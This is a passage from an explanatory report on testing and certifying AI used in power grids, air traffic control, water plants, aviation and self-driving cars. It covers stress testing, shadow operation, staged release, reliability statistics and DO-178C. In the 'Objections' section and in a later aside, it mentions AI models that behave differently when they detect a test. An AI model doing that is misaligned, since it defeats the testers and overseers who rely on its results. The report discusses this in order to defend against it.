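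Size is part of that gap. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026) reports that the largest grids in published work on AI agents had about 100 to 200 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. A mid-sized utility has about 1,000 buses and a large transmission operator about 10,000. The paper presents a 480-run experiment to test whether grid size and other choices affect an agent's performance. The experiment combines models from two vendors with six prompts and four grid sizes, from 100 to 100,000 buses. It repeats each combination ten times because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt.

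In Britain, AI agents have sat an exam designed for trainee air traffic controllers. Project Bluebird, a partnership of the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has built a digital twin of UK airspace. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, describe adapting NATS's basic training course for AI agents. Agents can practise on about 30 exercises, but the exam exercises stay hidden, as they do for human trainees. In the exam, an agent controls three simulated half-hour sessions while an instructor watches and grades its safety, controlling, planning and coordination. A certified assessor then reads the reports, and the agent must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

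Human graders may disagree, so the researchers also had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 sessions, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. The exam leaves out radio communication and human factors, which a human trainee must master.

The agents described in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* failed their first exam. Richard Cannon of NATS explains that the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up in real time, and it then sometimes struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon attributes the failure to a lack of processing power rather than to the agent's method, so a test that didn't run in real time could easily have missed it.

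### Hardware in the loop and fault injection

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a real controller runs while a computer simulates the plant. The simulator sends the controller the signals its sensors would produce, and the controller's commands change the simulation. This kind of test can expose a message that arrives too late or a number that doesn't fit the space reserved for it.

Before the Ariane 5 launch, engineers simulated the flight many times, but they used other software in place of the real guidance unit, which they considered proven on Ariane 4. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with data from the actual flight. The engineers could have found the problem on the ground by running the same kind of test with the planned trajectory.

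In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault in a simulation or on test hardware, such as a dead sensor, a frozen reading or a delayed message, and check whether the system detects it and stays safe. Bloomfield and Rushby rely mostly on fault tolerance to make AI systems dependable, and fault injection tests it directly. At FirstEnergy, an engineer could have stopped the alarm software on a test system and noticed that nothing warned the operators.

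*AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026) tests an AI controller on simulated faults. The controller keeps a grid's frequency stable by adjusting how easily power flows along its lines. The tests use a simplified model of the UK grid in which a single line fails. Single failures are a natural place to start because grid operators aim to survive the loss of any one part, but the 2003 blackout followed the loss of three lines while the alarms were silent. A grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 possible single failures, almost 500,000 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, so testers can't run every combination.

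### Searching for failures automatically

One answer is to have software search for the combinations that cause a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues developed such a method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) and used it on ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system then under development. When two aircraft are about 20 to 40 seconds from a possible collision, ACAS X tells the pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. It was due to replace TCAS, the system airliners already carried.

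In adaptive stress testing, a second piece of software plays the adversary. It doesn't control the system under test, only the disturbances around it. In this study, the disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres when they were not following an instruction. The adversary learns from rewards:

| Event in the simulation | Reward for the adversary |
|---|---|
| Each step before the end | The logarithm of how likely the chosen disturbance is |
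| The simulation ends in a near collision | A fixed bonus |
| The simulation ends without one | A penalty equal to the aircraft's distance at their closest point |

The penalty shows whether the adversary is getting closer to a failure. The logarithms steer it toward likely failures rather than far-fetched ones. Adding them is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so a likelier series of disturbances gets a higher total. For example, three disturbances with likelihoods of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a combined likelihood of 0.01 and add −4.6 to the reward, while three with a likelihood of 0.1 each have a combined likelihood of 0.001 and add −6.9. Without the logarithms, the search might return only cases in which one pilot suddenly steers at the other aircraft, which no system could prevent.

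Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X without needing to know how it worked inside. The FAA gave them prototypes as finished programs, and they only had to control the simulator's random numbers so that they could replay any sequence of events. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. The encounters started from dangerous positions and the adversary was designed to cause failures, so these figures are not accident rates. Several of the two-aircraft cases depended on timing. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to react, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed back towards the other. In some three-aircraft cases,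 all three received the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. ACAS X coordinated aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

Random simulation, in which the simulator draws disturbances by chance, found no near collisions in 100 two-aircraft encounters. The adaptive search, given the same computing time on the same laptop, found more near collisions the longer it ran.

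They also used the method to compare ACAS X with TCAS. Starting from 2,700 encounters, they looked for sequences in which only one system failed. ACAS X failed in 28 and TCAS in 39. This fits large random simulations, in which ACAS X had reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%. The comparison also gave the developers specific cases in which ACAS X did worse, partly because it alerts pilots later to avoid unnecessary alarms.

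The results depend on the simulator, which gave ACAS X perfect sensor readings and assumed that pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay. A search that finds no failure may also have missed one. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that such methods give no guarantees because they do not cover every scenario. According to the same survey, researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models.

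The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces Stormbreaker, a testbed for AI in power systems built with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In its "limit discovery" mode, a simpler kind of search, testers keep making a scenario harder until the model fails. In another mode, they change one component at a time, such as the prompt, tools or environment, to measure its effect. The department argues that an ordinary benchmark varies only the model and can therefore fail to predict how the whole system will perform in a changing setting.

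### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the AI receives live data and logs what it would have done, while the existing controller or operator stays in charge. The live data may include readings from miscalibrated sensors, missing values and odd operating practices that the simulator lacks. NATS plans to use this stage for air traffic control. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* says agents will work on live traffic data so that researchers can compare the agents' decisions with the controllers'. The team prepared with historic flight records and planned the live trials for 2026, according to Aerospace America.

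*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of what shadow operation adds. The researchers ran a series of checks on upgrades to a simulated robot before activating them. The shadow stage revealed 40% of upgrade regressions that isolated tests alone did not show. With the full series of checks, the robot completed 67.4% of its tasks and never activated an unsafe upgrade. When the researchers installed every upgrade directly, the robot completed 72.9%, but by the last of six rounds 60% of activations were unsafe. The shadow stage also ran in simulation, so the study doesn't show how many more problems live data would reveal.

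The main weakness of shadow operation is that the process never responds to the AI. A dosing model might have let water quality drift for an hour, but the existing controller corrects the drift within minutes, so the trial doesn't show how the model would respond to the effects of its own mistake. High agreement between the AI and the operator may mean only that the trial was uneventful, and when they disagree, someone has to work out which was right.

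*BALLAST* (2026) proposes specific criteria for leaving this stage. The paper describes a security system for water plants that keeps changing their control configuration to make attacks harder and relies on a digital twin to keep the changes safe. At a new plant, the system would first observe for 14 days without changing anything. It could move on only after the twin's prediction error had stayed below a set limit for seven days in a row. A clear criterion prevents managers from ending the stage just because they are behind schedule. However, two weeks of observation in June would not show how the twin performs during a winter flood.

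### Limited release and the CrowdStrike outage

After shadow operation, some developers switch the AI on everywhere at once. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) treats this as an option, alongside a gradual "canary" release in which the new model handles only part of the traffic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends a limited release for most safety-critical networks, with full deployment only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the rollback to the old version.

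The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is the best-known example of why software updates should be released in stages, though it did not involve AI control. Microsoft estimated that a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations.

The update contained data that CrowdStrike's software used to detect suspicious behaviour. The software supplied 20 input values, but the new data made it look for a 21st, so it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Earlier updates of the same type had worked because they accepted anything in the 21st position. The company's automatic check passed the file because the check also had a flaw. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of the software itself, but it sent this kind of data to everyone at once because new threats can spread quickly.

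CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others could not start properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Releasing the update to a small group first would probably have exposed the fault within minutes, because affected machines crashed almost immediately. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for such updates. An operator whose supplier updates an AI model remotely faces a similar risk, but an update that makes the model worse may not cause a crash, so the operator could take much longer to notice.

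The outage also shows why engineers should test returning to an earlier version before they need to do it. In Qin and colleagues' simulations, this worked in only 79.8% of the cases where an upgrade went wrong after activation.

Operators can limit a release in ways other than restricting the number of machines. In its second phase, *BALLAST* would act for 14 days with a doubled safety margin and at half its normal frequency, and any violation would return the plant to a fixed configuration. To pass, it would need to make 5,000 changes without a violation, which would take almost the full 14 days at a minimum of four minutes per change.

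A British trial of AI in live air traffic limits when flights can be changed and by how much. Google's AI forecasts where aircraft will leave condensation trails that warm the climate, and controllers over the north-east Atlantic will tell some flights to change altitude by up to 2,000 feet. McDermott (2026), in *The UK and Google are testing changes to flight paths*, reports that the trial will run on about 20 to 40 days in each of two winters, when there is less traffic. About 10,000 flights should pass through on those days, and 1% to 5% of them would change course. The organisers chose these limits partly to measure the climate benefit. Because the trial runs only in winter, it will provide little evidence about busy summer days.

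Some systems are hard to divide. A water company can start with one treatment line, but the parts of a power grid affect each other within seconds, so a limited release in one part may still disturb customers in others.

### What nine national agencies advise

CISA and ASD's ACSC published their guidance in December 2025 with seven other agencies, from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their advice on testing follows much the same order. Operators should start on test infrastructure, where simple simulations let them repeat tests quickly. They should then move to more realistic systems that are not in service, including hardware in the loop. They should move the AI into production only after "sufficient" testing on those systems, and then to test it further. Simulated controllers can speed up testing when physical effects don't matter.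 Operators should also check that the AI responds quickly enough and works with existing equipment, as they would for any new OT system.

The agencies want operators to set thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. They also want operators to add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety and incident procedures, along with steps for bypassing or replacing it.

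They should know how often the AI raises false alarms and misses real problems, and compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose 5 of 1,000 generators will fail next month. A model that finds 4 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones would raise about 54 alarms, about 50 of them false.

Beyond asking for tests, the agencies warn against using language models for safety decisions, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. Good test results don't fully remove this concern, since an invented reading can look as credible to an operator as a real one. The warning does not rule out using a language model to search manuals or summarise maintenance records.

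The guidance contains little detail on test design. The agencies do not explain how to choose scenarios, how long a stage should last, what makes testing "sufficient" or how to set the thresholds for reverting. In a fictional example, an operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The target is 25% less downtime, but false alarms need only be "rare". Some vagueness is unavoidable in advice for dams, factories and power stations alike. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly address office IT, so operators will not easily find the missing detail there.

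### Objections to relying on tests

One objection is that simulators omit whatever nobody thought of. Project Bluebird's team was still adding weather to its digital twin after the first exams, although any controller knows that storms matter. Less obvious omissions can last much longer. Automated search doesn't solve this problem, because it can only combine disturbances that someone has put in the simulator.

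Live data is the best available way to test for events that nobody expected, because shadow operation and limited release include whatever happens during the trial. Engineers can then add each surprise to the simulator and repeat the earlier tests. But a rare event may not occur during a trial of a few weeks. How much confidence a given amount of testing can justify is a statistical question, and an operator still needs a fallback for events that didn't occur at any stage of testing.

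The other objection is that some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, so good results may not carry over to live service. This applies mainly to general-purpose language models, and much less to a small model that predicts a chemical dose. Testers can make detection harder by using realistic data and hidden operating points, and shadow operation removes many of the clues because the data is real. Testers still can't be certain that a model hasn't detected the test, so they also need to compare its behaviour in service with its behaviour in the tests.

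## How much confidence testing can give

A test that ends without a failure is evidence that failures are rare, and statistics can show how rare. For most software the answer is good enough. For the most critical functions it isn't, for these reasons:

1. Some functions must fail no more than about once in a billion hours.
2. If testers know nothing else about a system, a test without failures justifies confidence only for a period about as long as the test itself.
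3. Nobody can run a realistic test for a billion hours.
4. So testing alone can't show that such a function is safe enough.

Avoiding this conclusion requires lowering the target, using other knowledge about the system, or collecting far more experience.

### One failure in a billion hours

The target comes from civil aviation, where it applies to each "catastrophic failure condition", a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the number to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that the design of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They concluded that system failures should cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard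 was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, which limited each to one occurrence in a billion hours.

The number is therefore based on rough estimates, and the FAA does not treat it as a goal for the accident rate. The agency keeps it because aircraft designed with it have been acceptably safe in service. Meeting the number is not enough, however, if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

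Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered the billion-hour target reasonable for aircraft. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, they calculated that a system that just met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems. Many functions in a water plant or control room need much less reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby describe assurance of one failure in a thousand as weak and one in a million as modest.

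### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability of failure, p, in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still believable after such a result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below about 3/n. A system with a higher probability of failure would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such runs of n trials. The rule also works for hours of continuous operation.

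| Target | Failure-free hours needed | One copy running non-stop | 1,000 copies running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| One failure in a million hours | 3 million | About 340 years | 125 days |
| One failure in a billion hours | 3 billion | About 340,000 years | About 340 years |

After a year without a failure, an operator with a single control room can be 95% confident only that its system fails no more than about once in four months. If K-water's 43 plants all ran the same system in similar conditions and none had a failure for a year, K-water could be equally confident that the system at each plant fails no more than about once in 14 years. That may be enough for a function whose failures people can correct in time, but it is far from enough for one whose failure would kill people.

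One failure during the test raises the upper bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. If engineers then correct the fault, the system has changed, and strictly they should start counting again. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't.

### The classic calculations

Bloomfield and Rushby put the testing time for the aviation target at about 115,000 years, or well over a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Their figure is about a third of the one in the table because it requires only even odds of success instead of 95% confidence. It relies on a result from Littlewood and Strigini. If an observer with no prior knowledge of a system sees it run for T hours without failing, the observer's probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is T ÷ (T + t). After 1,000 failure-free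 hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight and calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see its first failure. Testing one copy, they would wait more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

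They also examined three possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how much a program improves as testers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The remaining bugs take increasingly long to find because those that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

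Another shortcut is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli found that this could work for software that receives few inputs. If each test took a tenth of a second, software with one input a day would need about 16 months of testing to meet their target, but software with one input a minute would need 1,900 years. Computers have become much faster since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible, but say this makes other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment can be trusted.

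The remaining shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict, because separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same hard inputs. Testers could confirm that the versions of an ultra-reliable system fail independently only by running them long enough to observe joint failures, which again takes far too long. AI models trained on similar data could also tend to fail together.

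According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for critical software but recognises that it is hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

### What the arithmetic assumes

Even a modest claim, such as one failure in 1,000 trials, depends on assumptions that AI can strain.

The tests must be a random sample of real use. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that testers need an accurate description of how often each situation arises and must sample from it correctly. Video frames from one sunny afternoon are not independent trials, even if there are 10,000 of them. Cases that an adaptive search picks for their difficulty are useful for finding faults, but they aren't a random sample either. Years of river data describe use reasonably well for a model that doses coagulant, at least within its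 operational design domain, but nobody can predict with much accuracy how staff will use a language model they can ask anything.

Testers also need a reliable way to judge whether each trial succeeded. A collision is easy to recognize as a failure, but checking a model's diagnosis of a vibrating pump may take an engineer hours, and two engineers may disagree. If the method of judging always misses a certain kind of error, more tests won't reveal it.

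For old test results to still apply, the system must stay the same, or someone must show that the change didn't matter. A supplier's monthly model updates change the system, and so does retraining on fresh data. An AI agent that remembers earlier work can change without any update.

Finally, test results predict future performance only if the future resembles the past. Equipment wears out, customers change their habits and attackers learn. These changes affect conventional software too, but they especially affect a learned model because its accuracy depends on new data resembling its training data. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test would fail this condition completely.

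A small predictive model with fixed settings can nearly meet all these conditions for a limited time. A general-purpose language model has difficulty meeting each of them, so many successful trials are weaker evidence of how often it will fail in service.

### Adding knowledge to tests

The discouraging calculations apply to testers who know nothing else about the system. Aircraft makers know a great deal, because they must examine the requirements, design and code to meet aviation standards. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how this knowledge can reduce the amount of testing needed.

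Suppose the examination leaves engineers 95% confident that a system has no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this prior confidence with the test results and assumes the worst about anything the prior doesn't specify. With this prior, a system that runs for n hours without a failure is likely to run for another 10n hours without one.

If examination makes engineers 95% confident that a system has no faults, the chance that it will never fail from a design error is at least 95% before testing begins. The remaining risk comes mainly from faults that are too rare to appear in the test but frequent enough to appear in service. If a faulty system fails at a constant rate, then after n hours of testing without failure, the chance of another 10n hours without failure is about 96%, even at the worst possible rate. For someone with no prior knowledge, the chance would be only about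 9%. Nearly all the confidence therefore comes from the examination, and the test adds about one percentage point. If the engineers should have been only 50% confident, the 96% falls to about 60%.

A second idea, "bootstrapping", gathers the evidence in stages. An aircraft type may need a billion safe hours over its whole life, but only a few aircraft fly in the first year. If they fly 100,000 hours between them, the tenfold gain means that 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin, and ten copies could complete them in six weeks. A first year without failures then helps to justify the next, when more aircraft are in service, and so on.

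Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, criticises bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when there is justified prior confidence, but objects that early users bear more risk than later ones. They agree about the risk but consider the practice ethical, because the estimated risk is tolerable from the first day and further experience only lowers the estimate. This is a fair reply if the prior confidence is sound, but if it isn't, the first passengers bear the risk of testing that should have been done before they rode.

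Bootstrapping also assumes that no failures occur, so operators need a plan for when one does. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating. That improvement depends on prompt reporting and honest investigation, which commercial aviation requires by law.

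### Prior confidence in a learned model

Engineers can't inspect a learned model as they inspect conventional code, so it is hard to see how they could be 95% confident that it has no faults. Many models also have known faults from the start. An image classifier that is right on 99.9% of its test images is wrong on one in a thousand, so its developers can't be 95% confident that it has no faults.

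A developer might point to its record with similar systems instead. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. Without other information, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is 80% after three successes and 95% after 18. A use counts as a success only if the system reached the required reliability, which might take decades of service to establish. The new system must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity, even for conventional software.

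For small models, mathematical proof can give more confidence than testing. Researchers have proved safety properties of neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. However, *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that exact methods become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. A proof also covers only the properties someone wrote down, and only if the mathematical description matches the system's real operating conditions. Ariane 5's requirements did not match the rocket's actual flight conditions.

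Engineers can also avoid needing such confidence in the AI. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the wider system so that it doesn't depend on ultra-reliable software, for example by putting the critical functions in a separate, simpler component that engineers can examine properly.

### A proposed statistical certificate

Levy and Perl propose a way to certify an AI model without examining how it works internally. They point out that laws such as the EU AI Act require developers to manage risk but don't state an acceptable failure rate or how to measure one. In their proposal, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of disturbances the model must tolerate. The developer then tests the model against these limits with two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA.

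For a camera that detects pedestrians, the tools would work as follows:

1. Take an image that the model classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare.
2. For each copy, record how much confidence the model gives to the most likely wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a standard mathematical transformation and check again.
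4. Use the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure.
5. Repeat this for many images, average the results, and use a formula called Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how far the average could be from the true value.

Fitting a curve lets the tools estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear among the altered copies. The method's weak point is that the estimate depends on the shape of the curve's far end, where there is little or no data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if the scores aren't normally distributed, which often happens when testers introduce typing errors into a language model's input. In one such case, the tools estimated that the model would be robust 94.44% of the time, and the exact figure was 94.61%. The difference of 0.17 percentage points is small for a model that fails about one time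 in twenty, but it is more than a million times larger than a target failure rate of one in a billion.

The last step can require an impractically large sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, limiting the error to one in a thousand with 99% confidence takes about 2.3 million sampled images. Limiting it to one in a billion takes about 2.3 billion billion, far more than the rule of three requires. Levy and Perl use the aviation target in their example of an automatic braking system, and say that developers can calculate the required sample size in advance. They don't give the number, but it is too large for such a certificate to be attainable. Their example is a proof of concept and doesn't include a measured failure rate for a real braking system.

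They also acknowledge other limits. Random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range. Their first stage may be more useful than their second, because it would require an authority to decide how much safety margin is enough before anyone sees the results. Europe's nuclear stress tests measured safety margins without deciding this beforehand.

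### What 271 million driverless miles show

The self-driving taxi company Waymo has far more operating experience than any developer could gather by testing a few copies of a system. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

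| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The differences are statistically significant. By these figures, Waymo's cars had about three crashes in the more serious category, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo did the analysis itself, but its methods have passed peer review and other researchers can download the data. The company adjusted the benchmark for where its cars drive and, with injury crashes, for accidents that people don't report to the police. The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive person.

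The data support much weaker conclusions about deaths. Waymo counts them together with serious injuries, and its cars have still driven relatively few miles for measuring something so rare. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American average at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 11 per billion miles, roughly the same as that average. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest one death per billion miles as a starting target. To support that, the cars would need to drive three billion miles without a death, eleven times what they have driven so far. The public may demand a still lower rate.

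Waymo also updated its software and expanded its service while accumulating these miles, so they don't all come from the same system. The record is good evidence that the company's development process has worked so far on these streets, but weaker evidence about the next software release or different roads. Waymo says the comparison does not establish whether its cars are "safe enough", which it tries to determine before each release with a separate safety case.

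An average can hide failures in particular conditions, as Waymo's freeway rides show. Waymo opened these rides to the public in November 2025. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May 2026. In May, Waymo paused all freeway rides to improve how its software handled construction zones and flooded roads (Miami Herald, *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*). It then recalled the software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, states that a car could enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed if it failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo later resumed freeway rides, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting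 to run on freeways again*).

The injury rates could not have revealed the construction-zone defect. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone does not add to the injury count. Even with freeways included, a dangerous response to one uncommon situation would barely change an average over hundreds of millions of miles. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that earlier recalls also concerned particular situations, including flooded roads and stopped school buses. A hazard analysis could have listed all these situations, and engineers could have tested each one separately.

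## What aviation certification offers

Examining how engineers built a system can justify more confidence in it than testing alone. Civil aviation has some of the strictest rules for this kind of examination, and the makers of flight controls, engine controls and autopilots have followed them for decades.

Industry standards contain most of the detail. ARP4754B describes how to develop an aircraft's systems, and ARP4761A describes how to assess their safety. SAE International, a standards body, published both in December 2023 to replace older editions. DO-178C, from 2011, covers software. The FAA and EASA accept these standards as a way to comply with the law, though the standards are not law themselves.

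### From a hazard to an assurance level

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the ways each function could fail and classify each "failure condition" by its effect. A jet's thrust reverser, for example, redirects engine thrust forwards after touchdown to slow the aircraft. A reverser that stays shut after landing is a minor problem if the brakes can stop the aircraft, but one that opens in flight can destroy it. In May 1991 this happened to a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing out of Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. Tests at lower speeds had led Boeing to expect that pilots would keep control after such a failure.

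The classification determines both how rare the failure must be and how strictly engineers must develop the systems that could cause it:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or death or serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
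| Major | A significant loss of safety margin or a much higher crew workload | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | A slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

Engineers then make a preliminary assessment of the proposed design. They use fault trees to divide the target among the design's parts, such as the valve, locks and controller that help keep the reverser shut. They also look for common causes of failure, such as a fire that damages neighbouring parts or a design error in two units of the same type. Once the design is complete, they repeat the analysis with real failure data to check that the aircraft meets the targets. No single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophe.

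Engineers can get a valve's failure rate from service records, but nobody can measure a rate of one failure in a billion hours for software. DO-178C therefore does not assign software a failure rate, and the safety argument uses an assurance level instead. Level A means that engineers developed and checked the software in the strictest way. Experience suggests that such software rarely fails, but nobody has shown that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

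A manufacturer can also lower the required level by using independent parts. If two parts would both have to fail before the reverser opened in flight, ARP4754B may allow the manufacturer to develop both to level B instead of one to level A.

### What level A demands

DO-178C sets objectives for planning, requirements, design, coding and testing. Some require independence, meaning someone other than the author must do the checking.

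| Level | Objectives | Objectives that require independence | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | No requirement |

At level A, engineers must be able to trace each system requirement through two layers of software requirements to the code and its tests, and trace each piece of code back to the requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that code with no requirement behind it counts as a problem even if it works correctly. Such code may do something nobody intended or tested.

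The last column of the table concerns structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. On the Airbus A320 of the early 1990s, the reversers would open only if the aircraft's weight was on both main landing gears and the pilot had selected reverse. In simplified form, four tests cover this decision:

| Test | Weight on left gear | Weight on right gear | Reverse selected | Required result |
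|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Stay shut |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Stay shut |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Stay shut |

Suppose a programmer wrote "left or right" where the requirement had "left and right". Test 1 alone could run every statement, which is enough for level C, and would pass. Tests 1 and 2 together produce both outcomes, which is enough for level B, and would also pass. Level A requires tests in which each condition changes the result by itself. It therefore needs tests 3 and 4, which would both expose the mistake. For ten conditions, level A usually takes about 11 tests instead of the 1,024 needed for every combination.

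These checks could not show that the requirements were right. In September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw, banked slightly because the crew expected a crosswind. The software followed its requirements exactly and kept the reversers closed until both main gears carried the aircraft's weight. The second gear took the weight about nine seconds after the first, so the reversers opened late. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

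### Where the method fails for a neural network

The program that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers. A team could develop that program to level A, with full traceability, but the network's behavior depends almost entirely on its weights, the numbers set during training.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company that want approval for machine-learning systems, but in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* they are frank about which steps stop working. People cannot interpret individual weights, so an engineer cannot link a weight to a requirement. If a network had learned to control the reverser from recorded landings, none of its weights would represent "weight on the left gear".

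Structural coverage also loses most of its value for neural networks. In ordinary code, a line that no test has reached is a sign of possible unintended behaviour. In a network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Any unintended behaviour is spread over the same weights as the intended behaviour, so coverage does not reveal it.

The main difficulty with the small, fixed networks proposed for aircraft is that engineers cannot derive a network's behaviour from requirements or predict from a few tests how it will treat other inputs. Many descriptions of the problem blame randomness, which does affect language models, but Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the outputs of a trained network are neither random nor unpredictable.

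Engineers can still classify the failure conditions, build fault trees, test the network against its system requirements and control which version goes into the aircraft. But they lose the detailed argument connecting the requirement to the finished function, which is where much of the confidence in level A software comes from.

### Learning assurance

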